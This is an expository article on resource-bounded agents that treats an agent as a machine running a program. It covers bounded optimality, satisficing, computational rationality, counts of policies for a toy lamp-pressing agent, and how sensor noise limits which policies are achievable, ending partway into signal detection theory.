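# Bounded agents as machines: how limits on sensing, memory and processing time define resource-constrained cognition

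## Why limited agents are described as machines

A bounded agent is anything that senses and acts with limited equipment, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* lists the limits that come with having a body: senses of finite resolution, a ceiling on the speed and power of information processing, and imperfect memory. Theorists accept that these limits exist but disagree about how much they should count in saying how an agent ought to choose or explaining how it does choose. One answer, which developed in artificial intelligence research in the 1980s and 1990s and then spread to psychology, treats the agent as a machine that runs a program. The theorist holds the machine fixed and treats the program as the part that could have been different. A limit, or *bound*, is then a property of the machine that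 makes some behaviors impossible whatever program it runs.

### The basic terms

For a goalkeeper facing a penalty kick, an *observation* is what her senses deliver at one moment, such as the angle of the kicker's hips. An *action* is what she does with her muscles at one moment, such as leaning, diving left or standing still. Doing nothing also counts as an action, which matters because an agent usually does nothing while it is still thinking. Her *history* is everything she has observed and done so far, in order, including the kicks she faced last season.

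A *policy* gives the probability of each action after every possible history. For example, after a certain kind of run-up from a certain kind of kicker, a goalkeeper's policy might be to dive left seven times in ten, dive right twice and stay put once. The whole policy is far larger than any plan in her head, since it covers kickers she will never meet. A fixed policy still allows for learning, because her history after fifty penalties differs from her history after one, and the policy can give different probabilities after each history.

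A *program* is the procedure that produces the policy, for instance "watch the standing foot and go the way it points". Different programs can produce the same policy, just as adding up a bill in different orders gives the same total. The *machine* is what runs the program, here her eyes, nerves, memory and muscles, with their delays and errors. A week of training can change her program, but not how long a signal takes to get from her eye to her leg.

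A policy is *computable* if some program, given as much time and storage as it needs, can work out the right probabilities for any history. For example, a goalkeeper's policy of diving to where the ball is heading is computable, because an analyst with film of the kick, a laptop and an afternoon can work out the ball's destination from the first part of its flight. That answer would come too late for the goalkeeper to use. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) therefore uses a second word, *feasible*, for a policy that some program on the given machine can produce when the action is due. The feasible policies are a much smaller set than the computable ones.

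### What goes wrong with perfect rationality

The older standard of good choice, which makes no mention of a machine, is that a perfectly rational agent acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely the agent believes each to be. Russell and Subramanian trace the idea from Aristotle's ethics through Arnauld and Mill to the formal decision theory of Ramsey and of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The standard requires the calculation to take no time, but it does not require omniscience, since the agent works from its own beliefs. Herbert Simon, the economist who did most to establish the subject, called a closely related notion *substantive* rationality, and observed that it depends on the actor only through his goals, with the environment determining the rest. On this view, a goalkeeper and a supercomputer that both want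 to keep the ball out should do the same thing.

How much calculation this asks for is easy to underestimate. Even a modest-sounding rule, that one should not hold contradictory beliefs, is already too much for anyone. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered a stock of only 140 logically independent beliefs. Checking it takes about $1.4 \times 10^{42}$ steps, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the job at 20 billion years for a very fast supercomputer. (The entry describes the steps as pairs of beliefs, which cannot be right, as 140 beliefs make fewer than ten thousand pairs. The figure matches $2^{140}$, the number of ways to mark each belief true or false.)

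Chess is the clearest case because the rules are complete and neither player has hidden information. In principle, a program can follow every line of play to the end of the game and pick the move that does best against the best replies. Russell and Subramanian call such an agent *calculatively rational*, meaning that it eventually returns what would have been the rational choice when it began to deliberate. Their chess program may take $10^{50}$ times too long to do so. In a tournament, each player's clock has a small flag that falls when time runs out, and that player loses. The falling flag is an observation like any other, but a program that searches to the end keeps searching regardless. So although the program is computing the best move, the policy it produces on a real computer is to make no move and lose on time.

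A natural fix is to have the agent choose the best use of its thinking time before each move. The statistician I. J. Good proposed something like this under the name "type II rationality", but choosing how to think also takes time, so the same difficulty applies to that choice.

Russell and Subramanian's solution is to evaluate programs instead of individual moves. In their example, the chess player is a personal computer with eight megabytes of program memory. That is about 67 million binary digits, so the number of different programs that fit is finite, at 2 to the power of about 67 million. A much smaller number of them play legal chess, and one or more of these have the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters under tournament rules, including the time limits. Russell and Subramanian call such a program *bounded-optimal*. Nobody knows which programs qualify, but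 at least one must exist, and the computer can run it. Perfect rationality, by contrast, is unattainable in all but trivial environments.

The definition includes a machine because the best program has to be chosen from those the agent could run, and these depend on its memory, speed and sensors. "As well as it can" has no definite meaning for a limited agent until those limits are specified. The standard for judging an agent is therefore relative to its machine. A computer with twice the memory has to meet a higher standard, and a theorist who describes the machine wrongly will get a precise answer that applies to a different machine.

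### From Simon to computational rationality

The central idea is forty years older than the chess example. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon began from the distinction that every theory of choice makes between the variables an organism controls and the conditions it must take as given. He argued that what we call the environment "may lie, in part, within the skin of the ...". His example is an animal's maximum running speed, which limits what the animal can do and which it must take as given. Limits on computational capacity, he added, may enter the definition of rational choice in the same way.

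He was interested in which approximations organisms use, not in finding the best program within those limits. In the same passage, he allows that these approximations may not be the best, even at the level of computation organisms can handle.

The term *bounded optimality* came out of medical computing. *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) describes an automated system in an intensive-care unit that calculates the probability that a patient has a certain respiratory condition. Longer computation gives a more precise probability, and so a better decision about a risky treatment, but the patient is gasping for breath while the system computes. Horvitz multiplies the value of the answer by a discount factor that shrinks with delay. The product rises, peaks and then falls, and the system should stop computing and act at the peak. If the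 patient gets worse, the discount factor shrinks faster, and a cruder method that improves quickly at the start becomes better than the method that would be best with more time. If blood pressure collapses, a stored default rule that needs almost no computing may be better than both. Horvitz's curves are qualitative and aren't accompanied by measurements, but they show that the best method can change with the time available, even when the medical question stays the same.

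Horvitz used "bounded optimality" to mean getting the most utility out of a reasoning system, given assumptions about the problems it will face and the resources it has for reasoning. He also warned that the notion might not be well defined in every setting. His later web page, *Bounded optimality*, explicitly states that different sets of constraints on a system's hardware and software define different classes of bounded optimality.

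Game theorists had meanwhile found that limiting players can make cooperation possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When unlimited players know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is for both to betray in every round. Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, and that number is not too large for the length of the game. Russell and Subramanian regard this as a bounded-optimality result, though it was not called one, with the bound on memory instead of speed. They attribute the result to the shift from selecting actions to selecting programs.

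In 1995 they made the idea of bounded optimality precise enough to prove results about it. They separated the program from the architecture that runs it and showed how to construct bounded-optimal programs for some very simple machines, using an automated mail sorter as an example. They also claimed that artificial intelligence as a whole could usefully be characterised as the study of bounded optimality, though they conceded that this claim "may, or may not, stand the test of time".

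Psychologists adopted the definition to explain the behaviour of organisms whose programs are already running, rather than to decide which program to install. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, propose assuming that learning, culture or evolution has fitted the program to the machine and its surroundings, deriving what the best program would do, and comparing that with what people do. They count everything between perceptual input and muscular output as part of the machine, so they treat noisy senses, a small memory and slow processing in the same way, whether or not these limits are "cognitive". They avoided the name "bounded rationality" because readers had come to associate it with a rejection of optimality, although they quote Simon's remark about the skin in a footnote as a characterisation very close to their own.

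### How this differs from satisficing and from lists of biases

The association with rejecting optimality comes from the other half of Simon's 1955 paper. There he describes someone selling a house who considers any price above 15,000 dollars satisfactory and any price below it unsatisfactory. Simon answers the objection that 25,000 dollars is plainly better than 16,000 partly by noting that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to take or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller is *satisficing*, which means searching until an option reaches a preset aspiration level and then stopping. This can greatly reduce the search. Simon tried a procedure of this kind on two chess positions, where a sequence of sixteen moves allows something like $10^{24}$ legal variations, and needed to examine fewer than a hundred.

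In the vocabulary above, satisficing is a family of decision programs that differ in where they set the threshold. Bounded optimality is a test that any program can pass or fail, and a satisficing program may well pass it. For example, if a seller receives offers one at a time and cannot go back to a buyer she has refused, a price threshold could be the best program her machine can run, although this has to be shown. Russell and Subramanian note that one can calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but that Simon's approach leaves the rest of the agent's design fixed, so it never compares the threshold rule with a different kind of program.

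Satisficing and bounded optimality differ in substance as well as vocabulary. On a common reading, reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon meant "good enough" as the standard of rational action itself, not as the next best thing to optimising. The difficulty with this position is setting the threshold. Someone whose standard for a good enough car is very low will buy the first one on the lot, and it is not obvious that finding a sensible standard is any easier than optimising. Under bounded optimality, the theorist or designer looks for the best threshold, so the agent only has to apply it. Horvitz objected on more practical grounds that simple satisficing methods may fall well short of what a more careful analysis would achieve, and that the loss may be serious in high-stakes decisions such as medical ones.

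The other related approach is the heuristics-and-biases programme of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon changes the standard to suit the agent, while this programme keeps the standard and uses human limitations to show that people fall short of it. A catalogue of such failures is useful, but it does not establish which ones a person could have avoided with the abilities she has. If the goalkeeper dives too early, she may have a bad habit, or she may be doing the best anyone could with her reaction time. Her record of goals conceded does not show which explanation is right.

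In *Utility Maximization and Bounds on Human Information Processing*, Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) acknowledge that theorists had recognised limits of this kind since the 1950s. They consider their approach new because it writes the limits into the maximisation problem from the start. When the resulting prediction fails, they revise their account of the limits and test again. They say they assume optimality throughout and do not test it, so the approach depends heavily on how carefully the theorist describes the machine.

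To model the goalkeeper, a theorist would first specify how blurred her view of the ball is, how much of the run-up she can remember, and how long each processing step between seeing the ball and moving her legs takes. The theorist then works out which policies a program could produce in her under those limits, and picks the program with the highest expected utility in the kind of match she has trained for. The theorist can then compare the program's dives with hers shot by shot and, where they differ, look for the mistake first in the specification.

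## Writing down the machine and the policies it can produce

A goalkeeper sees and does too many things to list, so the definition is easier to set out with a much simpler agent. Suppose an agent can sense only a lamp, which shows either red or green at each moment. Each time, the agent presses either a left or a right button, and it can do nothing else. The example leaves out rewards for now, because the theorist has to list what the agent could do before asking what it would do best. With so few options, one can count every policy and see exactly which ones a limit removes.

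### Machine, program and policy

Lewis and colleagues define three sets for a machine $M$. The *observation set* $O_M$ contains everything the sensors can deliver at one moment, here red and green. The *action set* $A_M$ contains everything the effectors can do at one moment, here a left press and a right press. The *program space* $\mathcal{P}_M$ contains every program that can run on the machine.

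The theorist chooses how finely to describe the machine's observations and actions. Observations can range from images on the retina to objects sorted into categories, and actions can range from muscle signals to plans to travel to a distant city. Programs can also include steps that an outside observer cannot see, such as rehearsing something or retrieving a memory.

Choosing one program $P$ from the program space gives a complete agent. As it runs, it generates a history $o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t$, which alternates observations and actions and ends with an observation that the agent has yet to act on. For every such history, the machine and program together fix the probability of each action:

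$$G_{\langle M,P\rangle} : (O_M A_M)^t\, O_M \times A_M \to [0,1]$$

The bracket stands for $t$ completed rounds of observing and acting, and the $O_M$ after it stands for the observation that has just arrived. The policy is this mapping, and its output is the probability of a given action, a number between 0 and 1. If the lamp agent's program is "left on red, right on green", then after the history red, left, green, the policy gives a right press probability 1 and a left press probability 0. If the program tosses a fair coin each time, both probabilities are always one half.

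The machine's *policy set* contains every policy produced by a program in $\mathcal{P}_M$. Lewis and colleagues compare it with the *full policy set*, which contains every computable mapping from the same histories to probabilities of the same actions. The full policy set depends only on $O_M$ and $A_M$. They claim that the policy set of any bounded machine is a strict subset of the full one, meaning it leaves out at least one policy.

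One of their examples is signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s to study how people detect faint signals. The observation is a noisy signal strength on a continuous scale, and the two actions are "yes" and "no". A program is a single number, the threshold above which the agent answers yes, so the program space is the set of all thresholds. A policy of saying yes to moderate signals and no to very strong ones belongs to the full policy set, but no threshold produces it.

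### What counts as a bound

Lewis and colleagues define bounds as the "machinery that computes mappings from perceptual inputs to effector outputs". They intend this definition to cover limits such as an unsteady hand or a slow *primitive computation*, a basic processing step that the theorist doesn't analyse further. A theorist can also mix levels of description, for example by combining a shortage of some neurotransmitter with a person's choice of strategy. They also let the machine include assumptions about what the agent has learned from earlier experience, though this is more open to dispute.

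The criterion excludes models that do not map between perception and action. For example, a model of how people store lists of words isn't yet a machine in this sense if it leaves out how the words get in and how the stored list affects what the person does. The criterion is also useful when a proposed limit is vague. "Limited attention" in the lamp agent could mean that it misses every second color, or that it registers every color too late for the next press. These two limits remove different policies, so the theorist has to choose between them.

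The criterion also excludes anything that belongs to the agent's surroundings or goals. A broken lamp isn't a bound on the agent, and neither is a deadline, although the machine's slowness can make the agent miss one. Russell and Subramanian place deadlines mainly in the utility function, because a moment is a deadline only if acting after it no longer helps.

A property of the machinery is a bound only if it rules out policies the agent could otherwise produce. Suppose one lamp agent takes one second to turn a color into a press and another takes two. If the lamp changes once a minute, both agents can produce the same policies, so the extra second isn't a bound. It becomes one if the lamp changes every second and a half, because the slower agent can no longer respond to a color while the lamp is still showing it.

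### How the machine gets from one moment to the next

The policy takes the whole history as its input, but a physical machine never has its whole history available. It has the newest observation and whatever its memory has kept. Russell and Subramanian's definition, which is the older of the two, makes this explicit. They call the machine an *architecture* and define it as a function that carries a program through one moment:

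$$M : \mathcal{L}_M \times I \times O \to I \times A$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the finite set of programs the architecture can run, which corresponds to Lewis and colleagues' $\mathcal{P}_M$, and $I$ is the set of internal states its memory can be in. $O$ and $A$ are again the observations and actions. The architecture takes the program, the current internal state and the current observation, and returns a new internal state and an action. It repeats this step with the new state when the next observation arrives. The program stays the same, so earlier lamps can affect a press only through the internal state.

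The architecture executes only a finite number of instructions in one moment, so the program may not reach a decision before the moment ends. If it doesn't, the agent takes a null action or repeats its previous one, depending on the programmer's design. An action can therefore be a response to something the agent observed much earlier.

When the architecture starts from a given internal state, it returns one action for each observation it receives. Each program $l$ thus yields one mapping from observation sequences to actions, which Russell and Subramanian write as $\mathrm{Agent}(l, M)$. This mapping is a deterministic policy. Its input omits the agent's past actions, but this loses nothing if the agent never randomises, because the program and the lamps so far determine every press. If the agent does randomise, its past presses are extra information, and Lewis and colleagues include them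 in their histories.

A more recent definition, from *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023), uses nearly the same parts. Satinder Singh co-wrote both this paper and *Computational Rationality*. The definition consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule for updating the state after each action and observation, and a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Abel and colleagues point out that updating a state step by step is more restrictive than summarising a whole history at once.

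The lamp agent shows why. The question "which color came first?" has only two answers, but a machine with two states cannot keep track of the answer. Its starting state must also stand for one of the answers, say "red came first". The machine must leave that state if the first lamp is green, but stay in it if the first lamp was red and a later one is green. It cannot do both, because in each case it is in the same state and sees the same color.

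In Abel and colleagues' version, the action depends only on the state after the update, so the state must also record the current color. An agent that presses left on red and right on green therefore needs two states by their count, but only one by Russell and Subramanian's, because the latter's architecture reads the color directly. Comparing memory sizes across papers requires checking which convention each one uses. The counts below use Russell and Subramanian's.

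### Counting the lamp agent's policies

Over three moments, the agent may have seen any of 14 observation sequences when it presses a button. There are two possible sequences at the first moment, four at the second and eight at the third. A deterministic policy assigns one button to each sequence, so there are $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ deterministic policies. (If the histories include the agent's own presses, there are 42 of them instead of 14, but any one deterministic policy can reach only 14.)

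A machine with no memory has a single internal state and can respond only to the color in front of it. Its program assigns one button to red and one to green, so there are four possible programs and four policies.

A machine with one bit of memory has two internal states. Its program needs four entries, one for each combination of state and color, and each entry specifies the next state and the button to press. There are four ways to fill in each entry, so there are $4^4 = 256$ programs. One of them presses left if the lamp has kept its color and right if it has changed, using the bit to store the previous color. (It has to start as though an earlier lamp had been red or green.)

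The 256 programs produce fewer than 256 policies, because many of them make no use of the memory bit. In 64 programs, the machine never leaves its starting state. In another 48, it changes state but presses the same buttons in both states. These 112 programs produce only the four memoryless policies. Each of the remaining 144 produces a distinct policy, for a total of 148, less than one percent of the 16,384.

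Some of the missing policies are simple, such as "press left twice and then right, whatever the lamp shows". Suppose the lamp stays red throughout. If the machine remains in its starting state after the first press, it will also remain there after the second and press left a third time. If it moves to its other state, it has to press left there too, so neither state can produce the right press.

| Moments | Observation sequences | All deterministic policies | Policies with no memory | Policies with one bit |
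|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 4 | 40 |
| 3 | 14 | 16,384 | 4 | 148 |
| 4 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 4 | 148 |

The one-bit column stops growing at 148 because any two of these programs that ever behave differently do so within three moments for some sequence of lamps. The number of deterministic policies in the full set passes a billion at the fourth moment.

### How a fixed policy can learn

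The goalkeeper can learn under a fixed policy because her history keeps growing. Lewis and colleagues call a fixed mapping the most general definition possible, since the history can influence behavior in any way.

One bit of memory is enough to show this. Suppose the lamp now reports on the agent's last press, with green for correct and red for wrong, and the right-hand button is correct. The program stores the last button pressed, repeats it after green and switches after red. If the agent starts with the left button, it sees red, switches to the right and stays there. If the correct button later changes to the left one, the agent makes one mistake and switches back. Most observers would say that the agent has learned which button works, but its program is one of the 256 above, and the program's four entries never change.

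According to Abel and colleagues, this holds for far more elaborate learners. The rule that updates an agent's state can include any rule by which the agent revises its own behavior, because the state includes every parameter that learning changes. They say their definition covers every agent implemented so far that has no access to random bits, including DQN and MuZero, two programs that learn to play games. Lewis and colleagues add that their framework does not distinguish learning from other behavior, though a scientist may want to.

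The theorist has to decide when the history starts, and the choice affects what a memory limit means. If the goalkeeper's history starts before her week of training, a single program covers her play before and after it, and her internal state has to hold everything the training taught her. If the history starts after the training, the training helped determine which program she now runs, so the lessons are already in the program and all of her memory is free for the match.

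### Why feasible is narrower than computable

Russell and Subramanian collect all the policies that some program on the machine implements:

$$\mathrm{Feasible}(M) = \{\, f : f = \mathrm{Agent}(l, M) \text{ for some } l \in \mathcal{L}_M \,\}$$

A feasible policy must meet two conditions that a computable policy need not. Its program must fit in the machine, and the machine must produce each action at the right moment, using only the finite number of instructions it can execute in that time. Suppose a lamp machine needs a whole moment to process a color. The policy "left on red, right on green" is very easy to compute, but this machine cannot produce it because it can respond, at best, to the previous color.

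The limit on program length alone removes most policies. The eight-megabyte chess computer, with $2^{26}$ bits of program memory, can hold only $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and each implements at most one policy. A lamp agent that runs forever has infinitely many computable policies, since for each moment there is a policy of pressing right at that moment and left at all others. Russell and Subramanian define perfect rationality using the best of all possible mappings, an even larger set because it includes mappings that no program could compute.

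Time limits can also separate the two sets. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about policies that must return an action within a limited number of steps. They use Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and let the step limit grow with the length $n$ of the observation. Let $g(n)$ be a smaller limit and $t(n)$ a larger one. If $g(n)$ grows more slowly than $t(n)/\log t(n)$, there is a task whose best policy needs at most a constant multiple of $t(n)$ steps, while every policy limited to $g(n)$ steps scores arbitrarily lower.

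The proof constructs a task in which each observation is the description of a program, followed by padding to make the observation long. The correct action, out of two, is the opposite of what the described program would choose given the same observation. Any program that keeps to the smaller time allowance chooses the wrong action when the observation describes that program itself. A program with the larger allowance has time to simulate the described program and choose the opposite action.

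This proves that such tasks exist, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary tasks are like this. If programs can be up to $K$ bits long, a given program receives its own description with probability $1/(2^{K+1}-2)$, which is tiny for any realistic $K$. The score is arbitrarily lower only because the penalty for a wrong answer has no limit. The construction also needs observations of unlimited length. In a related proof, Ghugare and colleagues note that when the set of possible inputs is finite, some program can give all the right answers in constant time. It can store them in a table if the machine has room.

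### Is the machine's policy set always smaller?

A bounded machine's policy set is a strict subset of the full set, partly by definition. Lewis and colleagues call a machine unbounded when its program space excludes none of the computable mappings, so a bounded machine excludes some. This definition alone doesn't settle whether a particular agent is bounded, because the answer depends on more than the agent.

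Whether a machine is bounded depends partly on the *horizon*, the number of moments the theorist considers. Over a single moment, the lamp machine with no memory produces all four deterministic policies, so its lack of memory isn't a bound. Over three moments, a machine needs six internal states to produce all 16,384. For the first two presses, it may need three states, one for each thing it might have seen before the current lamp (nothing, red or green). At the last press it no longer has to remember anything, so a state matters only for the button it gives to each color. There are four ways to assign buttons to the two colors, and the starting state already covers one of them, so three more states are enough. The six-state machine therefore has no bound on its deterministic policies over three moments, but it is bounded over four, because some policies then need at least seven states.

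The eight-megabyte computer has room for a longer table. A table that lists a button for every observation sequence over 25 moments has $2^{26}-2$ one-bit entries. It would fit in the program memory with two bits to spare, but that leaves no room for the instructions to read it. At 26 moments there are more deterministic policies than programs, so some policies have no program that produces them, however well the programmer compresses the table.

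Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that every agent is bounded over an unlimited horizon. They model an agent as a small computation running inside a larger one, which is its world. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends only on itself and its eight neighbors. The grid can carry out any computation, but an agent in it occupies a finite patch and so has a finite internal state. They conclude that, however large the patch, there are sequences of inputs and outputs the agent cannot realise.

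On this view, agents are bounded because they are part of the world, so theorists do not have to impose limits on them. Lewandowski and colleagues object that explicitly imposed limits can be ad hoc. They study agents that must never stop learning, and for this it may be enough to know that some limit always exists. But a psychologist explaining why a goalkeeper dives early needs to know which policies the goalkeeper cannot produce. She has to propose specific delays and memory limits, and even if they are ad hoc, she can test and discard them.

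Allowing probabilities makes the claim easier to satisfy, but also less interesting. Lewis and colleagues' policies can give a left press any computable probability, of which there are infinitely many. A machine with finitely many programs therefore cannot produce some policies, even over a single moment. For example, it might be able to press left with probability one half or one quarter, but not one third. These gaps are usually harmless, because when all deterministic policies are available, no randomising policy has a higher expected utility than the best of them. Randomising can help once limits have removed some deterministic policies, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives an example in which the usual link between deterministic and uniquely optimal policies does not hold.

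The answer also depends on how the theorist describes the observations and actions. $O_M$ and $A_M$ define the full policy set, so a limit written into either one removes no policies from that set. Suppose a lamp agent is color-blind and has no memory. If the observations are red and green, then over one moment it can produce only two of the four deterministic policies, always left and always right, so its color-blindness is a bound. If the only observation is "the lamp is lit", there are only two deterministic policies and the agent can produce both, so its color-blindness is no longer a bound, although the agent is the same. Similarly, a jammed right button is a bound only if the theorist lists a right press among the actions. Simon's example of an animal's maximum running speed could also go into either the machinery or the list of actions.

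Lewis and colleagues make choices of this kind themselves. In one of their models, of the Wason selection task, people see four cards and say which ones they would have to turn over to check a rule. The model has no bounds on the machine, but its action set contains only seven of the sixteen possible selections and excludes turning over all four cards. Another model covers a reading task in which people look along a row of six letter strings and decide whether all of them are words. Lewis and colleagues assign the noise in perception to the environment so that they can study the effect of delays separately, and note that they could have assigned it to the agent as a bound.

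The reading model also shows that a policy can be missing because of how the theorist defined the programs. At each step the simulated reader can move its eyes to the next string, answer yes or answer no. Every program is a pair of confidence thresholds, one for moving on and one for answering. Lewis and colleagues argue that the policy set must be a strict subset of what an ideal program could produce, because delays in the eyes and hands prevent the reader from using everything observed up to the step before acting. But requiring every program to be a pair of thresholds removes policies too. A person could presumably follow some other rule, such as answering after a fixed time, without being prevented by the limits of her eyes or hands. Lewis and colleagues explicitly allow theorists to limit the program space to the strategies that interest them. When the best program in such a model behaves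 differently from people, the policy people are following may be one that the theorist left out.

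## Adding sensor and motor noise

The color-blind lamp agent was bounded or not depending on whether the theorist listed red and green as separate observations. The same problem arises with a sensor that occasionally gets the color wrong, and it matters more there because almost every real sensor makes occasional errors. In *Noise in the nervous system*, Faisal, Selen and Wolpert (2008) define noise as random or unpredictable disturbances that are not part of a signal, and write that it affects every aspect of how the nervous system works. A theorist who models a person or an animal therefore has to include noise somewhere in the model.

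### Two places to put sensor noise

Suppose the lamp agent's sensor misreports the color one time in five, whichever color the lamp shows. The agent's job is to report the color, so its left button now means "red" and its right button means "green".

If the theorist defines the observation as the lamp's actual color, the error happens inside the machine and the noise counts as a bound. The full policy set then includes always pressing the button that matches the lamp, but no program can produce that policy, because every program gets the color through the faulty sensor.

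The theorist can also define the observation as the sensor's reading. The agent can then press the button that matches the reading, or follow any other policy it could produce with a perfect sensor. The error becomes part of the environment, which delivers the wrong color one time in five, so the error removes no policies.

Lewis and colleagues accept both definitions. They list perceptual noise among their examples of bounds, but in their reading model they assigned it to the environment. Their definition of an environment allows this because it requires a probability for each possible next observation after any history, and those probabilities can include the chance of a misreading.

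Lewis and colleagues also class signal detection theory as a bounded explanation, meaning one in which the machine's limits partly explain the behavior. This is hard to reconcile with the second definition. If the observation is the noisy signal, as in their summary of the theory, the noise is not a bound on the machine. The only remaining limit is that every program is a threshold, and in the standard version of the theory this does not reduce the agent's performance, because the best possible policy is a threshold anyway. They hold that behavior is not evidence of bounds when an unlimited machine would behave the same way. Their classification therefore makes sense only if the observation is the clean signal and the noise arises in the machine, which they do not state.

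Both definitions give the same predictions, because the lamp's color, the reading and the press have the same joint probabilities under each. The same program is therefore best and makes the same mistakes. But the explanation of those mistakes depends on the definition. A goalkeeper who misjudges shots in poor light is a limited agent under one definition and, under the other, an agent doing as well as anyone could with unreliable readings.

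Utility needs some care under the second definition because Lewis and colleagues assign it to histories of observations and actions, and a history of readings does not record whether the lamp was really red. The theorist must either use the average payoff given the readings or let the agent observe its payoff afterwards. Marzen's (2024) *Resource-rational reinforcement learning and sensorimotor causal states, and resource-rational maximiners* avoids the problem by making the reward depend on the true state of the world, which the agent never sees directly. Her environment includes a table $p(o \mid w)$, the probability of each observation $o$ in each world state $w$. This is standard practice in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards.

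Putting the noise in the machine is better for comparing agents. If one of two goalkeepers is short-sighted, both still face the same shots in the same environment, but they differ in which policies they can produce. If the noise were in the environment, giving the short-sighted goalkeeper glasses would count as changing her environment rather than her. Experimenters also tend to know the color of the lamp but not a subject's internal reading of it, so putting the noise in the machine defines its input as something they can measure. Putting the noise in the environment is useful for isolating some other limit, and it is the natural choice when the randomness really is outside the agent.

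Noise often arises both outside and inside the observer. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of someone looking down a street on a foggy night and deciding whether a person is approaching. The fog varies in density, which is external noise, and nerve cells respond differently to identical stimuli, which is internal noise. Even a laboratory light has some external noise. Geisler (1989), in *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, points out that light arrives as a random number of photons, so a nominally identical stimulus varies from moment to moment before it reaches the eye.

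### What the faulty sensor leaves possible

For the rest of the lamp example, we define the observation as the true color so that the noise counts as a bound and we can see its effect on the policy set. The agent has no memory, but it can randomise with any probability.

Two numbers describe such a policy: the chance of pressing "green" when the lamp is red, and the chance of pressing "green" when it is green. With a perfect sensor, the agent can choose both freely, so its policies fill the unit square. The ideal policy, which always reports the lamp's color correctly, is the corner $(0, 1)$.

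With the faulty sensor, the program can only set the chance of pressing "green" after a red reading, $q_R$, and after a green reading, $q_G$. A red lamp gives a red reading 80 percent of the time and a green one 20 percent of the time, so the two chances become

$$p_{\text{red}} = 0.8\,q_R + 0.2\,q_G, \qquad p_{\text{green}} = 0.2\,q_R + 0.8\,q_G$$

A program that never presses "green" still gives $(0, 0)$, and one that always presses it gives $(1, 1)$. A program that follows the reading gives $(0.2, 0.8)$, and one that does the opposite gives $(0.8, 0.2)$. These four points are the corners of a parallelogram, and programs that randomise fill the interior. Its area is $0.8^2 - 0.2^2 = 0.6$, so 60 percent of the square is still achievable with the faulty sensor.

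The lost policies all treat the two lamps differently. Policies that ignore the lamp remain available because sensor errors don't affect them. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $p_{\text{green}} - p_{\text{red}} = 0.6\,(q_G - q_R)$, so the agent's behavior differs between the two lamps by only 60 percent as much as its program's response differs between the two readings.

If a sensor is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the parallelogram covers a fraction $|1 - 2\varepsilon|$ of the square. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it collapses onto the diagonal, and the agent can do no more than a color-blind one. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it fills the whole square again. A sensor that is always wrong does not limit this agent, because a program can swap the buttons.

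Expected utility changes at a constant rate along any straight line in the square, so some corner of the parallelogram is always among the best policies. Which corner is best depends on the surroundings. If both colors are equally common and all mistakes are equally bad, the agent should follow the reading, and it will be right 80 percent of the time. If the lamp is instead red nine times in ten, the agent should ignore the sensor and always press "red", and it will be right 90 percent of the time.

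### The noise matrix

The same calculation works for any number of signals, readings and actions. Let $N(r \mid s)$ be the probability of reading $r$ when the clean signal is $s$, and let $\pi(a \mid r)$ be the program's probability of action $a$ after that reading. The agent's policy toward the clean signals is then

$$G(a \mid s) = \sum_r N(r \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid r)$$

The probabilities $N(r \mid s)$, arranged with one row for each signal, form the *noise matrix*. The faulty lamp sensor has the rows $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.8)$. The sum is a matrix product, so the theorist finds the noisy machine's policy set by multiplying every policy the program space allows by the same matrix. Marzen's table $p(o \mid w)$ has this form too. The theorist can treat the matrix as part of the machine or part of the world without changing the mathematics.

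If two rows of the matrix are identical, the agent must treat those two signals alike, whatever its program. Identical rows can therefore represent sensors that lose information without randomness. In human color vision, for example, physically different lights can match exactly because, as Geisler explains, the eye's color receptors use only three kinds of pigment.

When the agent acts over several moments, the sum runs over sequences of readings, and the agent's past actions affect the weights. Suppose the agent always presses the color its sensor reads and has just pressed "green" at a red lamp. Anyone who knows its program can infer that the sensor misread that lamp. So the weight on each sequence of readings has to be the probability of that sequence given both the lamps and the earlier presses.

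### Signal detection theory

Engineers worked out the first full theory of such an agent for receivers. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) imagined an observer who watches a varying voltage for a set time and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. They asked which decision method is best and what receiver would carry it out.

The version psychologists use combines all the evidence into one number. On Landy's foggy street, this number combines a faint smell of perfume, the sound of footsteps and a vague outline, and it is higher on average when someone is there. It varies from one occasion to the next in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, with the same spread whether or not there is a signal. The distance between the averages with and without a signal, measured in standard deviations of the noise, is the *sensitivity*, written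 $d'$ ("d prime").

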